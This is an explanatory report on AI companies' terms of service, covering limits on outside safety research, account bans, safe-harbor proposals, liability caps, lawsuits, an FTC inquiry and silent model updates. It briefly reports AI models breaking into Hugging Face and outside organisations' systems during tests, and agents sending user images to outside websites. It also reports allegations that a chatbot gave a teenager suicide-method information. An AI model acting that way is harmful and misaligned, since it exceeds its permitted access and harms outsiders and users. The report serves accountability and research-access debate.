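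Still, a cautious university lawyer has reason to worry about a clause that could apply. The company interprets the clause first, and it can close the tester's account before a court or arbitrator considers whether that interpretation is correct. The risk is greater for a tester that also builds AI models, such as a university lab or a start-up that sells safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that Cohere scored well in their wider assessment of what developers disclose, so a company can evidently publish a lot about its models and still discourage outside testing.

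### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, as WIRED first reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was systematically comparing it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

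Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes Anthropic as calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that companies routinely evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces her statement, which also called the decision to revoke access disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

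Both companies may have described the same work accurately. If an OpenAI engineer finds that Claude handles a message about self-harm better than GPT-5 does, she has carried out a safety evaluation. If she then adjusts GPT-5 to match, she has also used Claude to improve a competing product.

Anthropic's willingness to allow benchmarking is evidence that it didn't write the clause to prevent outside evaluation. However, it made that allowance in a statement to a reporter after cutting OpenAI off, and the clause still doesn't mention benchmarking. OpenAI was also an unusual tester because it had a press office and its own API to bargain with. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will enforce the clause against a large rival, but very little evidence of how it would treat a university.

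### Research that uses a model as a tool

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, and checked which of the other companies had an equivalent. Google's rules were broad and spread over several documents, which made it hard to work out which ones applied. All five companies banned abuse of their platforms, and these bans often covered bypassing safeguards.

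In security research, Davidson and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's ban on using its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". They found no direct link for requesting that review, which is a difficulty for a university group with a military grant. OpenAI also forbids users to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or a profile. Few people would want the police to use ChatGPT for such predictions, but Davidson and colleagues think the rule would also block research into online warning signs of extremist violence.

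Rules against inferring people's emotions can affect social scientists. Anthropic forbids customers from building systems that "infer emotions of a natural person", except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with similar exceptions. It also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. These rules prohibit a manager from scanning staff emails for signs of disloyalty, but they could also prevent a sociologist from using a model to look for loneliness in social media posts.

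Rules against deception make some psychology research difficult. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all have rules against impersonating humans, including passing a chatbot off as a person, which scammers could do to run romance scams. Anthropic also bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions. But psychologists often mislead participants for a short time, with an ethics committee's approval. A researcher can't easily test whether people can tell a chatbot from a human if the researcher has to tell them which one they are talking to.

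Davidson and colleagues based these findings on reading contracts, and they acknowledge that they still need to interview affected researchers. They didn't document any study that a company had refused to allow. Some clauses may also be narrower than they appear. Anthropic's rule on manipulation concerns a "product or service", which a laboratory experiment may not be. Its current policy also exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis that doesn't serve a banned purpose, so measuring the average mood of 100,000 posts might be allowed.

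Much of this research also uses a model to study something other than the model itself. A criminologist who can't use ChatGPT can download an open model instead, and the public doesn't miss out on any information about ChatGPT. Accountability suffers more when researchers want to study the product itself, because a psychologist who wants to know whether Claude can manipulate people has to run the experiment with Claude.

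Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms. It would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, as long as it had appropriate ethical oversight. They compare it to existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets.

### Suspending accounts and changing the rules

A company can enforce any of these clauses by closing an account. Anthropic may now do so if it suspects that a user "may have violated" its usage policy. In June 2024, its policy referred to cases where the company had learned of a violation, which sounds like a higher bar. A low bar is reasonable because Anthropic shouldn't have to wait for certainty when a user seems to be designing a nerve agent. But it also makes it easier to ban a researcher who is checking whether Claude would help with the design.

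OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a user whose activity "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to any detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover a tester who publishes an embarrassing result, though the company may never apply it that way.

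Outsiders often can't tell whether a suspension was justified. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* describes a security researcher, known online as log4j, who reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had deactivated their account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been posting about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's services to find or exploit flaws. As of 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed why it flagged the account.

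A suspended user can also lose more than access to a model. In late 2026, some developers using Google's AI tools lost their entire Google accounts, including email and stored files. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that Google admitted some of the bans were mistakes, and describes a largely automated appeals process that didn't make clear what users had done wrong. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then rewrote the terms for Antigravity, its coding tool, so that users who break its rules now lose access only to Antigravity. Bad publicity got the terms changed quickly, though Elon Musk's attention probably helped.

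Google's change helped users, but a company can use the same power to make its terms stricter. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law has changed. OpenAI promises consumers 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" them, and other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Companies do need to update their rules, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited new risks from AI agents, such as malware and cyberattacks. But a research project can last three years, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a change in the terms during that time could prevent a funded team from delivering a specific result it promised its funder.

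### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) gives the number of accounts the company banned in the first half of 2026. An earlier edition (2026) covers the second half of 2025.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
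| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's error rate across all 11.4 million bans is probably far below 10.6%, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Someone who runs 5,000 spam accounts has little reason to appeal when Anthropic closes them. An error rate of 10.6% would mean about 1.2 million mistaken bans in six months.

Dividing the reversals by all bans instead gives about 0.4%, which is probably too low. That calculation assumes every ban was correct unless the user appealed and won, but an innocent user may switch to Gemini rather than appeal. Anthropic also decides the appeals, so it can uphold a mistaken ban. Some reversals may be second chances for people who did break the rules. The 3.5% measures only how often people appealed.

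The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have become more careless about whom it bans or more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

The figures are even less informative about researchers, who could account for ten of the 11.4 million bans or ten thousand. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by type of user or by reason, and the bans cover breaches of several policies, including its rules on which countries may use Claude. A ban on a student in an unsupported country counts the same as a ban on a professor who was testing jailbreaks.

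Some cases would be hard to classify even with the complete record. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relays a New York Times report about scientists whom Anthropic banned in 2026. One had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, work that could have had a legitimate purpose. The researchers had reportedly bypassed geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether they meant any harm. The bans may have been correct under its rules but still have stopped useful medical research.

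An outside reviewer could estimate the error rate by examining the evidence for a random sample of, say, 1,000 bans. Publishing the number of bans for each reason would also help, and would reveal nothing about individual users.

### The safe-harbor proposal

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to punish good-faith research. They wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning.

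Much of their other evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they withheld the details of most suspensions to protect people's anonymity. They admitted that this sample was skewed because it left out researchers the terms had already deterred. This evidence supports the claim that suspensions happened, but it can't show how common they were.

The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers. The two laws that most concern American researchers are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbor, the company also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspends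 by mistake. Researchers need both promises because a company can end a project by closing an account, even if it never sues.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They also couldn't harm users or deliberately access other people's data. Longpre and colleagues thought it especially important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves in their policies on security research. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers instead. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. Alternatively, independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension.

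OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then asked Congress to include AI platforms in a proposed law that would protect research on social media. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government required them to. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the 2024 review's finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

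HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws, has published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that companies can adopt. A company that does so agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting parts of its terms and not to take legal action, even against a researcher who bypassed its safeguards. The research must avoid harm, and its results must serve mainly to improve safety or security. Copying a model to build a competing product may fall outside the definition of good-faith research, and so may refusing to share findings without payment. Whether the statement protects distillation therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, and it does not restrict ordinary benchmarking.

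HackerOne's text is closer to a legal safe harbor than a technical one. It doesn't explicitly promise to reinstate a researcher whose account an automated system has closed, and it doesn't provide for an independent judge of good faith. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so if a developer adopts the text but another company hosts the model, the host can still object to the test.

Anthropic has programmes that adjust safeguards for some users, including one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. They help professionals whose legitimate work keeps triggering Claude's filters. But applicants need Anthropic's approval, and permission to use Claude for biology doesn't by itself allow them to look for faults in Claude. Companies also negotiate access with particular evaluators, but this doesn't help researchers they haven't chosen.

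Outside testers have little legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue testers or close their accounts, and much AI safety research, such as testing a chatbot for racial bias, isn't security research in the usual sense. A company's promise also can't protect testers from criminal law, which matters when a test might produce illegal images. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall were still proposing that regulators create a safe harbor for benchmarking.

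### Would a safe harbor shelter attackers?

An attacker could claim to be a researcher, and a company that had promised to leave researchers alone might hesitate to act. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to steal data, or sold the jailbreak to criminals, would break the conditions and lose the protection. Klyman and colleagues add that hostile governments will look for the flaws anyway, so discouraging honest testers mostly means the public learns about the flaws later.

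This answer is convincing on lawsuits. A company loses little by promising not to sue people who follow its rules, since it can still sue everyone else. But Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing brings no additional safety risks. A tester can leak a jailbreak by accident, or publish it before the company has fixed it. The 90-day delay reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

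Suspensions are harder because the company has to decide while the activity is still going on. If a user is asking how to make a virus spread more easily, a fair review six months later may come too late. In areas where a single mistake could kill many people, it seems reasonable to require researchers to identify themselves and get approval first, preferably from someone other than the company. The scientists Anthropic banned would not have met that requirement, because they had reportedly hidden where they were and what they were doing.

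Requiring prior approval also has a drawback, since it can exclude independent researchers. Universities can vet their own staff fairly easily, but Southen, an artist looking into plagiarism, might have struggled to find an institution willing to vouch for him. For research like his, where the worst likely result is an embarrassing picture, a company could let people test first and investigate only if something went wrong.

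## Terms of service that limit liability, and the lawsuits that test them

The contracts that restrict researchers also largely determine who pays when an AI product's mistake costs an ordinary user money. Most of the relevant clauses are older than chatbots. Microsoft's apply to Xbox as well as to Copilot, its AI assistant.

### The clauses

A warranty is a promise about a product's quality. The law often adds such promises to a sale even if the seller never made them, for example that a kettle will boil water. Sellers use disclaimers of warranty to try to remove these promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft provide their consumer services "as is" and make customers accept the risk of using them.

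A liability cap limits what the company pays if it loses a case. In the consumer terms that apply outside Europe, OpenAI sets the cap at the customer's last 12 months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses six months of fees or $100. Microsoft's US Services Agreement (2025) caps liability at one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Suppose a man publishes a Copilot answer that falsely accuses his neighbour of fraud, and the neighbour sues Microsoft. Under the Copilot terms from Microsoft (2025), Microsoft could require the man to pay its damages and lawyers' fees. Anthropic's terms have a similar clause for individuals, while OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Even AI Companies Know Their Models Can't Be Trusted* treats Copilot's indemnity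 as if it made users give up all right to hold Microsoft liable. That is probably a misreading, because courts usually apply such clauses to claims by other people. The cap on liability limits the user's own claim.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and a class-action waiver stops customers from suing as a group. Microsoft's *Consumer Product and Service Agreement Updates* (2012) announced both for many of the company's American customers, a year after the US Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*. OpenAI's terms also contain both, but the consumer terms Anthropic adopted in October 2025 contain neither.

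### A lost deposit

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, has paid $20 a month for an AI assistant for the past year. She asks it to cancel a wedding venue booking before the refund deadline. The assistant replies that it has done so, but it hasn't, and she loses a $10,000 deposit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that Dana could recover | $240 | $120 | $20 |
| Most on a free account | $100 | $100 | $10 |
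| Individual users indemnify the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where she would bring the claim | Arbitration or small claims court | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration or small claims court |

These are the best results the contracts allow, and she might get less. OpenAI excludes "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow from a failure, as opposed to the value of the service itself. Its lawyers could argue that the deposit is such a loss and that she directly lost only part of her subscription. Anthropic's terms also exclude direct damages, one paragraph before they set the cap, so its lawyers could argue that she is owed nothing.

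The companies would also dispute that the mistake was theirs. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf, and Microsoft's terms make users "solely responsible" for the actions Copilot takes for them.

A more expensive subscription wouldn't help much. Anthropic's top Claude Max plan costs $200 a month, according to Hoodline's *SF AI Darling Anthropic Slammed With Class Action Over 'Max' Hype* (2026), so six months of payments would raise Dana's limit to $1,200.

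She would first have to send OpenAI a notice and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. She could then go to a company called National Arbitration and Mediation, where a retired judge or a California lawyer would normally hear the case by video. She wouldn't have to travel, and OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds her claim frivolous. She could also choose small claims court, but the cap would apply there too.

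Dana could have opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account, but few people think about lawsuits that soon after subscribing. If she had opted out, she would have to sue in San Francisco.

An arbitrator can question OpenAI and rule against it, which is most of what accountability requires. But arbitration does less for everyone else, because the hearing is private and the decision doesn't bind the next arbitrator. If the same fault cost 5,000 other customers their deposits, they might never hear that Dana had won.

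The class-action waiver matters more when the cap is low. Hardly any lawyer will take a case worth $240, but 50,000 such claims together are worth $12 million. Lawyers have responded to waivers by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which can cost a company a great deal in fees. OpenAI's terms therefore group similar claims into batches of up to 50 once at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers have filed within 90 days. Anthropic's customers can still try to sue together, and in June 2026 some of them filed a proposed class action alleging that Claude Max provides far less usage than advertised.

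The companies have decent reasons for limiting what they owe. A customer might use a $20 subscription for a birthday poem or a million-dollar property deal, and the company can't tell in advance which. If OpenAI had to insure every user against every bad answer, it would have to charge more or refuse more requests. Anthropic says in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without these limits. But these reasons don't explain why the limit should be $120 instead of, say, $5,000, and Dana had no chance to negotiate it.

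### When the advertising and the contract disagree

In April 2026, people noticed that Microsoft's consumer terms described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft responded that it intended Copilot for all uses, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company told PCMag the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and no longer reflected how people used the product, and that it would change the phrase in the next update.

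That may be true, but Microsoft had kept the phrase when it reorganised the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler". It still called Copilot entertainment, even though it had added rules for shopping through Copilot and for tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf. By November 2026, Microsoft was advertising Copilot as "AI built to help you get things done".

This clause is a contradiction. The same terms also warn that Copilot makes mistakes, which is reasonable. An accountant can tell her clients that she sometimes gets things wrong, but she can't sell them tax advice and then call it entertainment.

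OpenAI's health product is harder to judge. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's service terms rule out using its services for "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". They consider this somewhat at odds with the company's launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it said that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

The two can be consistent, since explaining what a cholesterol reading means is different from diagnosing heart disease. The wording also has a regulatory purpose. US law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so a company that disclaims both is more likely to avoid being regulated as a device maker. But many people who ask about a rash want to know what it is. OpenAI's consumer terms also forbid using an answer about a person for any purpose that could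 have a material impact on them, and list medical decisions as an example. Read literally, these terms prohibit a mother from using ChatGPT Health to decide whether her son needs a doctor. The disclaimer is a reasonable warning, but OpenAI's own figures show why it isn't believable as a description of how people will use the product.

Anthropic's case is the easiest to defend. Its usage policy classes healthcare as a high-risk use, for which a business must have a human review Claude's work and must tell the people affected that it uses AI. In the same month as OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases and helps with tasks such as prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The policy allows high-risk uses under these conditions, so Anthropic can sell a healthcare product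 without contradicting it, although Davidson and colleagues see a shift towards making money from a field that the company's terms mark as risky. It matters more whether anyone checks that businesses meet the conditions. If an insurance reviewer has only 90 seconds to approve each of Claude's recommendations, a human is involved but can't review them thoroughly.

### What a contract can't exclude

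OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all acknowledge that local law may override their limits on liability. How far it does depends on where the customer lives and the kind of harm she suffers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen California law, under which a company can't contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw*, that this rule applies to caps on liability as well as complete exclusions. The rule would help Dana only if she could show that someone at the company meant to harm her or lied to her.

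Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Sellers generally can't use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for physical injury. However, American courts usually leave purely financial losses to contract law, so product liability doesn't help Dana either. Lawyers also dispute whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and services usually come under negligence rules, which are more forgiving to companies.

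Consumers in Europe have more protection. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The EU has similar rules, under which some compulsory arbitration clauses may also be unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic give European users different contracts, but the version of Anthropic's terms that Planet Earth and Beyond quotes still caps liability at six months' fees or £100. A UK consumer could ask a judge to strike out the cap as unfair and would have a reasonable chance of success.

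The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit the liability it creates. Because the company holds the evidence, a court can order it to disclose relevant records, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, but not, for example, a lost deposit.

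### Suits by injured users' families

The private suits that have drawn the most attention concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

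That ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, so the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement may have compensated the family, but it didn't publicly establish what went wrong.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. If that number is right, it would show that the company's software had detected the danger.

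In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, which it said had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It relied partly on its terms of service, under which users under 18 need a parent's permission, no user may bypass safeguards, and users rely on answers at their own risk. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

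The argument looks weak as a contract defence, because a child can usually cancel a contract under California law and Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss. It is stronger as evidence about what happened, since a jury could reduce the damages if it decided that Adam had deliberately got round the safeguards. The Raines would then reply that a company with millions of teenage users should expect some of them to try.

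Causation is hard to prove in cases like these. A person who discusses suicide with a chatbot for months may have been in danger beforehand, and the transcript doesn't show what they would have done without the chatbot. Garcia and the Raines at least had conversations to put before a court, but a family that can't get into a dead relative's account may lack even that evidence.

### Suits by the states

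Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

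The states have to prove all of this, and the October cases are only weeks old. But the states avoid several of the obstacles Dana faces. An attorney general never accepted ChatGPT's terms, so the arbitration clause and the liability cap don't bind her. She can also ask for penalties and court orders on behalf of the public. If the case is about deception, she may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, only that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety.

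That last point makes OpenAI's public statements central. A disclaimer may help the company show that it warned people, but it may also help the states, which can ask why OpenAI's lawyers were more cautious than the people who wrote its advertisements.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) cites officials who say it started before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In mid-October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs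 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) then reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC hasn't accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law.

The FTC can use two main legal theories. Under the rules on deception, a company breaks the law if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Brinsa gives the example of a sales presentation that promises a business customer that the AI agents run in contained environments. If they don't, a disclaimer deep in the contract is unlikely to protect the seller, because the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement gives.

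Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. General worry about advanced AI doesn't count, but one incident that Brinsa describes might come closer. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The users hadn't opted out of model training, so OpenAI can say it was allowed to use the images. But agreeing to training doesn't mean agreeing to have a picture posted on an image-hosting site, and no user could have prevented it.

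Brinsa expects investigators to concentrate on what each company knew, when it knew it, and what it told customers in the meantime. Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incidents in its logs. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but that it ran those tests without them. A late discovery doesn't prove that a company broke the law. But an outsider could hardly check when Anthropic noticed the incidents, or its claim about the safeguards, without the power to demand records, which the FTC has.

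The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first case of deception or unfairness. It can get an order that requires the company to change its behavior, and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

### Should AI companies pay without proof of fault?

Most claims for negligence require the injured person to show that the company was careless. Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it regardless of carelessness or intent. He gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places has to compensate anyone the tiger hurts, however good the cage was.

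The best argument for applying strict liability to AI is that negligence is hard to prove without the developer's records. Hugging Face can show that OpenAI's models broke into its systems. To prove negligence, it would also have to show what precautions OpenAI took, which ones a careful developer would have taken, and whether they would have worked, and most of the relevant records belong to OpenAI. Strict liability makes much of that unnecessary. A claimant would still have to prove causation, which may mean establishing which version of a model gave an answer and what it did.

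Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule can make people careful without making them do less of a dangerous activity. Under that rule, a developer that takes every standard precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer risky tests. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no company could pay for the worst AI disasters, so courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become much worse.

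Kahn lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Whether a lawsuit works depends partly on whether the company can pay. According to the same edition of Kahn's newsletter, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, and a family that wins a judgment against a bankrupt company may collect very little. Legislators could require AI companies to carry insurance, as they do with drivers, but insurers need some idea of how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and nobody knows that yet for a new kind of agent.

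Open-source models are a worry because developers who publish a model's weights can't withdraw them or see how others use them. A university that faced unlimited liability for its model would probably not release it. Exempting open models from liability would protect the university, but it would also exempt models that may do serious damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source AI, though he competes with the people who make it.

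Another objection is that strict liability could hurt the businesses of AI developers' customers. If Anthropic had to pay whenever a legal start-up's Claude-based product gave bad advice, it might prefer to sell legal advice itself, since it would then control the product and keep the revenue. Strict liability could then leave even more of the market with the companies it was supposed to restrain. Dividing liability between the developer and the start-up would reduce this effect, but it would bring back the argument about who caused the harm.

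Strict liability could also make chatbots less useful. A model that answers a million medical questions will get some wrong even if it does better than most doctors, and doctors are liable only for negligence. If OpenAI had to pay for every wrong answer but earned nothing extra for the right ones, it would be tempted to stop its chatbots from answering medical questions.

These objections are much stronger for advice than for agents that break into computers. A person who asks for advice can get a second opinion, and benefits from the answers that are right. Hugging Face didn't ask OpenAI's models for anything and couldn't have avoided them, so it was much more like someone bitten by the tiger. A law could impose strict liability for harm that AI agents do to outsiders and keep negligence as the standard for bad answers.

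Dana would fall between the two, because she asked the assistant to act and it told her it had done so. She would recover her deposit under strict liability only if the law covered purely financial losses and barred companies from capping their liability for them by contract.

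## Changes to a model that its users are not told about

If Dana made the same request a month later and the assistant canceled the booking correctly, she would learn very little. The first failure could have been bad luck, or the company could have changed the assistant since, and the product would have the same name either way.

### What makes an update silent

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour for users and that the company doesn't publicly disclose. The company's motive doesn't matter, so quietly replacing a bad safety filter with a better one is a silent update, even if the model behind the filter hasn't changed.

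The standard used to score companies was stricter and required a disclosure to tie the change to a named model version and a date. A blog post that only announces a "more concise" chatbot would fail, because a customer couldn't tell which of her saved answers came before the change.

A disclosed update can be as disruptive as an undisclosed one, but customers know when to retest their own products. Answers can also vary when the model has not changed, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one partly by chance. The same question can get a good answer and, minutes later, a bad one. Telling a real change from random variation takes many repeated questions and some statistics.

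Faults are hard to separate from silent updates. A fault is a change the company didn't intend, but it often arrives inside a deliberate update. The company may not notice it for a while, and can't disclose it until it does. If the company then keeps quiet, its users are no better off than if it had made the change on purpose.

### Where a change can happen

A name like "Claude" or "ChatGPT" covers several parts, and the company can change any of them while keeping the name.

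| Part | What the company might do | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Train the model further, or compress it so that it runs more cheaply | Different knowledge, tone or skill |
| System prompt | Add a standing instruction to be brief | Shorter answers with steps missing |
| Safety classifier, a program that screens requests or answers | Make it stricter | A refusal where there used to be an answer |
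| Routing | Send some requests to another model | Good and bad answers under one name |
| Reasoning effort | Reduce the work the model does before it answers | Faster answers, more mistakes on hard problems |
| App | Pass less of the conversation to the model | A forgetful chatbot, though the API works as before |

Routing alone can measurably change a product's performance. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights, but Fable 5 is for the general public and routes risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the task.

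Abraham and Bucknall point out that AI governance frameworks mostly deal with a model's weights, although many changes happen elsewhere. The frameworks also tend to refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining either word. A rule that required new safety tests only after retraining would not cover a new system prompt, no matter how much it changed the model's answers.

### GPT-4 in 2023

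In the best-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of GPT-4's code that would run exactly as written fell from 52.0% to 10.0%, according to their published figures as relayed by Panin (2026) in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*.

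Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become stupider, but two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concluded that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on numbers that were prime, and reported an even bigger fall in its score, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a program could get full marks on that test by calling every number prime, without doing any arithmetic. If GPT-4's usual guess had switched from "prime" to "not prime", its score would collapse even though it was no worse at mathematics.

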